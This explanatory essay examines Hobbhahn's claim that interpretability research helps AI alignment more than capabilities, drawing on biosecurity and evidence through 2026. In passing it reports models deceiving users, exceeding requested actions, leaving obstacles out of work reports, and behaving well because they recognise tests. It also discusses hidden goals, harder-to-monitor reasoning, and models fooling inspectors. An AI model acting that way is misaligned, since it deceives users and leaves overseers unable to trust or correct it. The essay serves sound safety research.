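# Hobbhahn's "The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability": the argument that understanding AI models favours safety

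## What Hobbhahn claimed, and the comparison with biosecurity

*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* is an essay that Marius Hobbhahn published in September 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. It responds to the worry that people who study how neural networks work in order to make them safer may also give others the knowledge to make them more powerful. Hobbhahn had come across this worry in conversation and was not sure that anyone had written it down. He argues that this kind of research usually does more to make models safer than to make them more powerful.

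According to his CV, Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen at the time, working on Bayesian machine learning (methods for estimating how uncertain a model's predictions are). He also worked part-time for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, and held a grant for independent research on AI safety. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit. No programmer chooses them, and people cannot tell what the network has learned just by looking at them. When the network processes an input, it computes further numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Its mechanistic branch tries to work out the algorithms that a trained network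 has learned, often by finding "circuits", small groups of connected parts that together carry out one recognisable computation. Hobbhahn uses "interpretability" broadly to include the general science of deep learning, which studies why networks learn what they do.

Most of this work requires white-box access, the ability to read a model's weights and activations. Someone with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A guest on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, explained that a network can pass its tests and still be unsound, and that tools for examining its internals might reveal dangerous behaviour that appears only on very unusual inputs.

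Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and capabilities research tries to increase them. Alignment means making a system pursue the aims its developers intend.

### The thesis and its limits

Hobbhahn claims that interpretability tools have a defender's advantage "if they are used correctly", meaning that they improve alignment much more than they improve capabilities. He gives six reasons. The main one is that a clear understanding of a network helps alignment immediately, while using that understanding to build a stronger model takes further work.

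He never defines correct use. He comes closest at the end, where he advises researchers to think about possible harms before they publish and says they can share results with a select group or work privately from the start. He also thinks the advantage depends on the type of research. It is clearer for very general methods, such as the study of circuits, while a deep understanding of one particular phenomenon might have almost none. Some interpretability work could raise capabilities without meaningfully helping alignment. Hobbhahn expects this when researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but not well enough to explain why it improved. He compares this to scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power, which developers use to build better models without knowing why the formulas hold.

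Hobbhahn's one named example is Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples learns, much later and quite suddenly, to handle new ones. Hobbhahn saw some chance that this work would speed up training in the long run, though he thought Nanda was right to publish it. Nanda replied in the comments that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it dealt with toy models far from the frontier. A narrow result can offer little to alignment, as Hobbhahn thought, and also little to capabilities, as Nanda thought, so a researcher can't tell from its narrowness alone which it will help more.

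### Three lessons from biosecurity

The phrase "defender's advantage" comes from work on preventing pandemics. Hobbhahn says that he is not a biosecurity researcher, that his account probably lacks nuance, and that he drew it mostly from conversations and podcasts. He names one podcast episode, Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, which Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti released on 12 August 2022, a month before the essay. Esvelt runs a laboratory at MIT and proposed using CRISPR gene editing to spread a genetic change through a wild species. Sandbrink was a biosecurity researcher at Oxford.

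Hobbhahn begins with gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a potential pandemic virus to learn how to guard against it. He objects that the odds are against the defender from the start. A successful experiment certainly produces a dangerous virus, but it only might lead to a vaccine. Even if the vaccine works, someone can probably alter the virus enough to evade it, and doses may arrive too late to stop even the unaltered virus.

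In the interview, Esvelt estimated the risks and benefits of a related practice, searching for pandemic-capable viruses in nature. There are probably hundreds of these viruses, so any one that scientists identify has perhaps a 1 in 100 chance of jumping to humans this century. To persuade anyone to act, the scientists must publish its genome, and tens of thousands of people have the skills to build a virus from a genome. If there is a 1% chance each year that one of them builds and releases it, the expected number of deliberate releases over a century is one, compared with 0.01 natural pandemics averted, even if identifying the virus is certain to prevent the natural pandemic. The inputs are guesses, but because the ratio is 100 to 1, they could be far off and the expected releases would still outnumber the pandemics averted.

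Broad-spectrum vaccines, which protect against a whole family of viruses, have the opposite profile. Their developers do not need to find or create the most dangerous member of the family. Esvelt explained that nobody can run a normal trial of a vaccine against a virus that has never infected a person, but developers can test a broad vaccine against relatives of that virus that already circulate, win approval and stockpile it. Almost none of the experiments requires a complete genome, so laboratories could leave a critical piece of the genome out of what they publish.

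Preparation matters because pandemics move fast. According to Esvelt, Covid's Omicron variant infected more than a quarter of Americans within 100 days of being sequenced, which is too little time to develop, manufacture and distribute a new vaccine. Stockpiles of protective equipment and standby factories shorten the response, and Hobbhahn notes that they are unlikely to help anyone spread a virus. Esvelt was more guarded about vaccines than Hobbhahn's essay might suggest. He favoured building the capacity to produce them quickly, but said that no sensible military planner would accept it as a reliable defence. He put more hope in better protective suits and in ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, provided it proves safe for people, though Hobbhahn also considers equipment, shelters and ventilation even sturdier defences than broad vaccines.

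Hobbhahn in effect applies an older idea, differential technology development, to lines of research within a single field. This is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, so that the protection arrives first. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandbrink raised the idea at the start of the interview, when he was finishing a paper on it that is dated six days before Hobbhahn's post. In that paper, *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) name AI as one of the fields where the policy looks promising. They add the condition that somebody must be able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives.

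The other relevant literature deals with the offence-defence balance, a term from international relations for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, extended the term from weapons to pieces of knowledge. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because a programmer can usually write a complete fix within weeks and distribute it online. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge in the 1960s would have favoured attackers, because the design would not have helped anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe were warning AI researchers, who had adopted computer security's conclusions without checking that its conditions held in their own field. Hobbhahn borrows from biosecurity instead, so his argument also requires checking whether the conditions in biosecurity hold for AI.

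### How far the comparison holds

The comparison gives Hobbhahn a good question to ask of any research programme. It does much less to answer that question for interpretability.

The people who release a virus and those who develop a vaccine have opposite aims. In Hobbhahn's argument, nobody has to intend harm. The "offence" is a gain in capabilities, which AI companies routinely pursue, and one laboratory may employ both the people who pursue it and the people who work on alignment. This weakens a remedy that works tolerably well in biology. Sandbrink proposed giving dangerous genomes only to researchers with credentials and a legitimate purpose. Hobbhahn's select group would provide similar protection only if it excluded everyone who would use the results to build a stronger model, and that exclusion is hard to enforce inside a company.

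Shevlane and Dafoe's appendix on unintended harm fits the AI case better than their main text does. There they replace the attacker with people who are careless with a technology or who put other goals ahead of its risks, and the main remedy is to repair the technology itself. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg similarly distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky thing, from defensive ones, which leave it as it is. A vaccine is defensive and protects whoever takes it. Interpretability looks more like a safety technology, since a finding about a network protects people only when somebody retrains the network, restricts it or switches it off, and usually only the developer can do so. Sandberg's example of a safety technology is the coded lock on nuclear weapons. The US military resented the locks and took many years to put them into practice.

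The argument therefore depends heavily on the condition "if they are used correctly". Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) take a compatible view of AI systems in general in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that whether a system serves attack or defence depends mostly on how people develop, deploy and control it, and only in exceptional cases on the technology itself.

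Two other points in the interview fit poorly with Hobbhahn's use of it. Esvelt's complaint about pandemic research is that understanding the biology does not reliably help the defence, and the protections he trusts most work without any knowledge of the virus. Interpretability, however, is a way of understanding models. Esvelt called biology unusual in this respect and said that learning about a threat has almost always helped in the past, so his view leaves room for Hobbhahn's conclusion, but only by treating AI as unlike pandemics. Sandbrink was uneasy about general methods because gene therapists and vaccine developers were building all-purpose techniques for engineering viruses that could also work on pandemic ones. Generality favours the defender when the method is protective, but a general method for understanding networks might also show how to improve them, so it could help either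 side.

The two sides of Hobbhahn's comparison are also harder to measure against each other. Esvelt could compare his because both were deaths, but progress in alignment and progress in capabilities have no common unit. A gain in capabilities is not a harm in itself, but it becomes one if it arrives before developers know how to align the resulting system. Research that advanced alignment a lot and capabilities a little could still leave the world worse off, if the small gain in capabilities brought a dangerous system forward by some years. "Much more" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, and Hobbhahn gives no figures for it.

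### The other claim that the title suggests

Hobbhahn's thesis compares the effects of research on two fields. It is not about a contest between people and a model, although the title can be read that way, with the defender as an inspector who beats a deceptive model because of white-box access.

Hobbhahn does touch on the contest briefly in two places. He says that interpretability tools work on models of every level of ability, but adds in brackets that this might fail for highly capable AIs that want to hide information. Later he says that if deceptive alignment is the main source of risk, interpretability and related ways of understanding a network are the most straightforward defence. A day afterwards, in *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) defined deceptive alignment as when an AI system seems aligned and passes all relevant checks while it pursues some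 other goal. The system has learned what people want from it and behaves as if it shared that goal, so an AI that has simply misunderstood its task does not count.

That second essay shows that he was far from believing the inspector had the advantage. He wanted to counter deceptive systems by understanding them better, and he thought progress was possible, but he wrote that researchers were "very far away from having any tools to reliably detect" deception. He also asked readers whether it is harder to find something they have lost or something that somebody has hidden from them. The intuition that hidden things are harder to find suggests that the model has the advantage.

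One commenter on *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* soon mixed up the two claims, objecting that a superintelligent AI trained on the whole internet would have read about every published tool, would know what its inspectors expected to see, and could manipulate the result. Another commenter pointed out that this was a different threat from the one Hobbhahn discussed, that alignment research would raise capabilities and bring dangerous AI sooner. Either claim could hold without the other. Interpretability might help alignment far more than capabilities by exposing ordinary faults, even if a sufficiently clever model could always fool its inspectors. Conversely, inspectors might catch every deceptive model using methods that also helped the industry build stronger ones.

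## The six reasons, one by one

Hobbhahn gives six reasons why interpretability has a defender's advantage. (1) People can act on its findings at once, (2) it needs no new capabilities, (3) it needs no deployment, (4) it is general, (5) it may one day be very quick to apply, and (6) alignment needs it while capabilities research does not. Only the first and sixth compare what interpretability does for alignment with what it does for capabilities. The other four describe a convenient kind of alignment research, and could also be true of a tool that helped both fields equally. One commenter on *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* agreed only with the sixth, and was unsure that the first five would hold for the tools available when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives.

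### Acting on a finding

Hobbhahn imagines a tool that makes a network very easy to interpret. Someone who learned from it that a model was dangerous could turn the model off straight away, while someone who learned why a model performed badly would still have to develop an improvement. The tool might make that work easier, but alignment would benefit first and with less effort.

This argument compares the easiest use of a finding, turning off a dangerous model, with the engineering work of improving capabilities. Turning off the model prevents harm but leaves the developer without an aligned one. To get one, the developer has to change the training and check that the change worked, which is much the same kind of work as improving capabilities. The head start therefore applies to stopping a model, but much less clearly to repairing one. It also depends on the finding being right and on somebody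 having the power and the will to act on it. Hobbhahn concedes part of this in brackets, saying that people could turn off dangerous AIs "if this is still possible".

A real case came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within authorised limits and one about reporting the actions it had taken.

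So a company did act promptly on evidence of misalignment, but there is no sign that the evidence came from inside the model. According to the reports, it came from alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the predecessor, gives an idea of what such tests involve. Its alignment chapter covers whether the model respects warnings and restrictions, whether it deceives users about coding work or a broken search tool, and how it behaves in realistic work environments. A separate chapter covers how well people can monitor the model, largely through its written reasoning. Neither chapter has a heading on weights or activations. OpenAI may have examined the internals of GPT-6.1 Astra without saying so, but as far as outsiders can tell, observing its behaviour was enough. People can act at once on any trustworthy warning, whether or not it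 comes from interpretability.

The case also shows that the outcome depends heavily on who receives the warning. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company should not be making it. A less cautious company could have had the same results and released the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the system card, in which OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may well be better than GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. But honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, and OpenAI had evidently not solved the problem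 two months later.

Interpretability can at least show that a repair has failed. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and developers usually judge them by whether the model then does worse on questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside publicly available models that other researchers had trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Detecting this is the kind of immediate gain for alignment that Hobbhahn had in mind, although researchers still need to invent an unlearning method that works.

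### Studying a model without new capabilities or deployment

Hobbhahn says researchers can usually apply interpretability tools to models of any ability, from small networks to large language models. Some other approaches to alignment work only once models reach a certain level of capability. For example, OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research needs systems good enough to do it. This reason parallels the example of broad-spectrum vaccines.

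This reason assumes that what researchers learn from weaker models will still apply to the models that matter. Hobbhahn briefly makes an exception for highly capable AIs that want to hide information. People worried about deceptive alignment fear those models most, so this reason doesn't reassure them.

Later experience also suggests that interpretability research depends partly on progress in capabilities. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues write that researchers can now study new questions because more capable models show behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as scheming or noticing that they are being tested. When today's models are too limited to be good test cases, the team usually thinks it best to wait. A tool may work well on a small network but find nothing relevant there. Interpretability researchers do not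 have to build the stronger models themselves, since companies build them anyway.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by training a bad trait into an existing model. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which one group gave a model a hidden goal and a second group, who did not know it, practised extracting it. This uncomfortably resembles the gain-of-function research that Hobbhahn criticised, because the researchers create the hazard to study it. The risk seems much smaller, though, because a hidden goal makes a model less trustworthy without making it more capable.

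On deployment, Hobbhahn argues that researchers can use interpretability during training to watch for dangerous behaviour as it emerges. They might also avoid the risk of running a whole network by running only parts of it. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release is a good example of such early work. The model had shown misaligned behaviour 0% of the time in the company's existing alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind, which recounts the episode, cautions that in this kind of work it is hard to be sure that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness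 of the test and not from a side effect of the intervention.

Hobbhahn's other suggestion, studying a network in parts, looks harder than it did in 2022. Google DeepMind's list of obstacles includes self-repair, in which other components can compensate for one that researchers disable, making it hard to tell what the disabled component did. A part may also behave differently in isolation.

Deployment has also become less of a single event. OpenAI uses its models internally before it sells them, and Jain said that development should be safe in either setting. Some questions only come up later. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) quotes an older paper by Elhage and colleagues, who observed that people keep discovering unknown capabilities in large models years after training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes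 that Anthropic's interpretability researchers want to catch misbehaviour in deployment as well as in training, and have put a lot of effort into investigating past incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems.

Being able to work before deployment makes interpretability safer and more convenient to do, but it doesn't give alignment an edge over capabilities. Capabilities researchers don't need deployment either, and OpenAI's behavioural tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra before its release.

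### Generality, and the return of the neuron

As evidence that interpretability is general, Hobbhahn points out that the idea of circuits carried over from image networks to language models. The main difficulty, which concerns neurons, carried over too. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation for each input. Anthropic (2023) explained that the neuron had turned out to be a poor unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

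That was still the prevailing view when Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, layers or attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). Researchers had therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to re-express a model's activations in simpler pieces. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on these and then gave them lower priority. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the simpler pieces would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. Sparse autoencoders did remain good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

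During 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a language model's computation with as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. In October, Cammarata, who had helped to establish the older view, published a much bolder essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same. Nearly all the neurons in the new version's last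 layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original's. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and admits that the percentage depends on how much weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran a narrower and more careful test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fired for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs seem unrelated, but both times the neuron adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at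 once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a reader could still follow them.

Not everyone accepts the larger conclusion. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Two months earlier, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) had described a difficulty that readable neurons would not remove, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Even if researchers identified every meaningful component of a model, the weights would still appear to connect components that never work together, and some of those connections would be useless or harmful to the model's performance.

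Another difficulty is that larger models have more to read, although the same tools do work on models of very different ability, as Hobbhahn said. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models by keeping only the most active neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) and switching off the rest, until the predictions became slightly worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. All 23 models had public weights, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron findings hold for those companies' unpublished designs, though some of the findings probably do.

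The evidence for generality is therefore much better than it was in early 2025, at least for the individual parts of a network. Knowing what each part does still falls short of knowing what thousands of them do together. In Shone and Dunlap's practical tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A method that works on every network is also available to anyone who wants to improve one, so generality makes the tools more valuable but does not show who benefits more from them.

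### Speed

Hobbhahn makes his largest concession on preparation, one of the lessons from biosecurity. He writes that interpretability has no strong preparation advantage, because researchers need a network before they can interpret it. They cannot stockpile explanations as a health service stockpiles masks. He hopes instead that they will automate the work until they can interpret a network almost as fast as it trains, and step in when a dangerous circuit begins to form. In 2022 he was unsure whether this was realistic in the near future.

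Automation has since improved. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, then tested whether the descriptions predicted how the neurons would fire. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after fine-tuning, the later and shorter stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired earlier. If that holds widely, researchers could prepare by cataloguing a base model once, then look only for what had changed in each new version.

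Fast explanations can also be wrong. The automatic description of the "John" neuron, based on what made it fire, did not mention the name. Hobbhahn's reasons are also in some tension. He favours interpretability partly because, unlike automated alignment research, it does not have to wait for capable AI, but the speed he hopes for now seems likely to come from capable AI agents doing the interpreting. A company could use the same agents to look for ways to make the network stronger.

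### Necessity

Hobbhahn's last reason is that interpretability is approximately necessary for alignment and unnecessary for capabilities, a view he shares with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Someone who wants a more capable model can keep a change that raises its score without knowing why it worked. A good score is weaker evidence of alignment, because a model can behave well for the wrong reasons. Training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour might align a network, but Hobbhahn would still want to check that it had learned the right concept. He does not see how, in the long run, people can avoid having to understand the system in great detail.

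The half about capabilities is well supported. Sharkey and colleagues state that AI capabilities do not require human understanding of a network's mechanisms, and that developers almost never have it. If Hilton's figure is roughly right, companies built the best models of 2026 with almost no such understanding.

The half about alignment has fared worse. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, disappointed by its own progress and everyone else's. Sparse autoencoders still lose information when they re-express a model's activations, and the loss shows no sign of going away. Models now also reason in long chains and use outside tools, so the process researchers have to explain is far more complicated. Meanwhile, partial understanding has proved useful. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts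 and worked at least as well as anything from sparse autoencoders, and the researchers didn't need to know much about what was happening in the model. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team once aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully and now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Neither team has refuted Hobbhahn. He was writing about the long run, while they were deciding what to work on now, and Google DeepMind accepts that the ambitious programme might succeed with more time and investment. But their experience changes what he can claim. If alignment needs detailed understanding and researchers get only part of the way, they may do little for alignment while the by-products of their work still improve capabilities. If partial understanding is enough, the research helps alignment much sooner, but detailed understanding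 is not necessary. The commenter who accepted this reason similarly argued that a plan that cannot guarantee complete success may still improve the odds. The second case supports Hobbhahn's thesis better, though he would have to give up the strong form of his final reason.

Purely behavioural methods are the other challenge to the claim that interpretability is necessary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises the company's safeguards around isolated test environments, alignment tests, close monitoring of behaviour and protection against misuse. Such tests were enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. They were not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 0% was the kind of good score that Hobbhahn distrusted, and they may be getting weaker. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and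 that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. There is therefore a stronger case for checking models in some way that does not rely on their behaviour than when Hobbhahn made it, although a rough reading of a few activations might be enough.

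Even the strong form of the necessity argument would not by itself establish a defender's advantage. Hobbhahn's thesis is about how much interpretability helps each field, and a field can benefit greatly from something it does not need. Developers who can improve a model by trial and error may improve it faster if they understand how it works, and Hobbhahn does not estimate how much faster.

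## Does interpretability research also speed up AI capabilities?

In the comments on *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Neel Nanda asked what concern lay behind Hobbhahn's remark about Nanda's study of grokking. Hobbhahn replied that the study might help to explain why networks sometimes generalise quickly, and that other researchers might then change their training methods, making networks learn faster. Nanda thought any such effect would be indirect and extremely hard to model. It might come through the general science of deep learning, or through newcomers who took up interpretability and ended up advancing capabilities. He rated the benefit to alignment as minor to moderate but still thought it strongly outweighed the risk.

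### Three routes and a concession

Hobbhahn soon took up the question at greater length with Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They describe three routes from understanding a network to improving it. First, an attempt to make a network more interpretable might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no case of this. Second, a finding might motivate somebody else's capabilities research, and they knew of two papers that cited Anthropic's work as motivation. Third, better tools might let developers iterate faster, because a developer who can reliably tell whether a network has learned a concept needs fewer attempts to teach it.

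They noted that most past advances came from high-level insights and trial and error, without detailed understanding of networks. But they thought interpretability's potential to raise capabilities was likely "proportional to its usefulness for alignment", because better tools yield better insights for both. If so, the lack of capability gains so far offers little reassurance, since it might only mean that interpretability was too far behind the best models to be useful, which could change once it caught up.

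This concession removes much of the support for a general defender's advantage. Hobbhahn and Chan now said that there was no general answer and that researchers had to judge each project separately. Still, two quantities can be proportional without being equal, and an example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the ratio between them.

Suppose that without interpretability research, solving alignment would take 10 years and building dangerously capable AI would take 8, so alignment would come two years too late. If interpretability makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research 1.1 times as fast, alignment takes 10/1.5 = 6.7 years and dangerously capable AI takes 8/1.1 = 7.3, so alignment comes first. If it makes both 1.5 times as fast, they take 6.7 and 5.3 years. Alignment is still late, and dangerously capable AI arrives sooner than it would have without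 the research. With these starting figures, alignment comes first only if its speed-up factor is more than 10/8 = 1.25 times the factor for capabilities.

If capabilities research always gains a fifth as much speed as alignment research (10% when alignment gains 50%), alignment comes first once interpretability has sped it up by more than a third, and it stays first with further progress. But if capabilities research gains at least four-fifths as much, no amount of progress in interpretability will put alignment first. Hobbhahn and Chan's concession is consistent with both cases, and nobody has measured the ratio between the two gains.

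### What to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier work first to a small number of trusted people and organisations. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, since these can change how people design and train networks. They thought detection methods were safer, such as probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as dishonesty. Finding another circuit of a familiar kind, in their view, carried very little risk. This partly reverses Hobbhahn's 2022 view that the defender's advantage was clearest for very general methods, because he and Chan now wanted to hold back the most general insights.

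They urged caution because nobody can take back a publication and because a few findings account for most of the impact. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. Their example was a breakthrough in understanding superposition that might make language models much easier to interpret but also cut their computing costs by a factor of ten. If Cammarata is right that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic tangled neurons, this breakthrough may never come, though another might.

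The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan invited to comment disagreed widely. Richard Ngo would publish almost everything and thought many other issues were more worrying. Nanda also opposed secrecy. He expected that if interpretability ever produced real understanding, its benefits to alignment and capabilities would be fairly correlated, but he thought it was far better than most capabilities research. He cared more about which projects people choose than about whether they publish, because he thought work that is harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper agreed that researchers should often avoid such work, but he doubted that mechanistic interpretability mattered much to engineers working on either alignment or capabilities. He also said that methods for making networks more interpretable usually made them perform worse.

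That trade-off now has at least one exception. In Cammarata's experiment, the last layer of Inception v1 became readable because of changes that designers had introduced to help deep networks learn better. Capabilities research improved interpretability as a side effect, a possibility that Hobbhahn's comparison leaves out.

Lucius Bushnaq took the concession about proportionality furthest. He thought alignment probably required enough understanding to write a language model as good as GPT-2 by hand, as an ordinary program. He expected that anyone with that understanding could improve capabilities enormously, because developers had found current designs largely by guesswork and were probably far from the limits of their hardware and data. He therefore wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements and vetting before they needed them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research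 Institute, favoured a large interpretability community that shared its results only among its members and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

One of the two papers that had worried people introduced a network design called H3. It built on Anthropic's 2022 work on induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. Anthropic presented preliminary evidence that these circuits might account for most of a language model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

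Induction heads rely on attention, the component that lets a transformer (the standard design for language models) compare each token with every earlier one. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model avoids this by updating a running summary, called the state, as it processes the text. At each step *i* it computes a new state from the previous state and the current input, *xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ*, where *A* and *B* are matrices learned in training. Such models needed less computation for long texts but were worse at language.

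To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two artificial tasks from research on induction heads. In one, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, it has to remember pairs, so that after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" it answers 2. Small attention models scored 100% on both. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the marker task, where guessing would score 5%, and 86% and 78% on the pairs task. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were poor at recalling particular tokens and at comparing tokens across a text. They designed the H3 layer to do both, and it scored 100% on the marker task and 99.8% on the pairs task.

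The improvement carried over to real text. The test used models with about 125 million parameters and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The better of two earlier state space designs scored 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did best, at 19.6. For a text of *N* tokens, the compute needed grows with *N*² for attention and roughly *N* log *N* for H3. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens therefore takes 100 times as much compute with attention and about 13 times as much with H3.

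Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) went further and replaced attention altogether. Its model matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, and at 64,000 tokens its main component ran 100 times as fast as attention. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a LessWrong post about the two papers, quotes the acknowledgements, where the Hyena team thanks researchers for "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers" and cites the work on induction heads and a 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues, evidently the grokking study. Within five months of Nanda's exchange with Hobbhahn, capabilities researchers were crediting the work he had considered least worrying, at least as inspiration.

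This is good evidence for the second of Hobbhahn and Chan's routes, motivation, but interpretability's contribution was fairly modest. It gave Fu and colleagues an easy test that exposed a weakness and a reason to think the weakness mattered, but they still had to invent the remedy. They also cite a separate source for the task with pairs, so they might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's work.

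Chan replied to the LessWrong post that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none Chan knew of had contributed to state-of-the-art models or held up as models grew. Chan attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that build in human knowledge. But Chan warned against taking much comfort from this record, because so few advances last that each case is weak evidence, and a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

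### Whether capability gains come more easily

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of interpretability as a route to safety, argues that its insights will be easier to use for capabilities than for safety because capabilities are easier to measure. If an insight makes a model cheaper to run, its developer can see the saving at once, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a model has become safer. Segerie's example is the logit lens, a method for reading predictions out of a network's middle layers. It had not become a system for detecting deception, but other researchers had used a very similar method to make models run faster. They did not cite the logit lens, so they may well have developed their method independently.

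Hobbhahn's sixth reason is that capabilities researchers have less need for understanding because they can simply look at the score. Segerie draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, since researchers can also use the score to see quickly which insights from interpretability are worth keeping.

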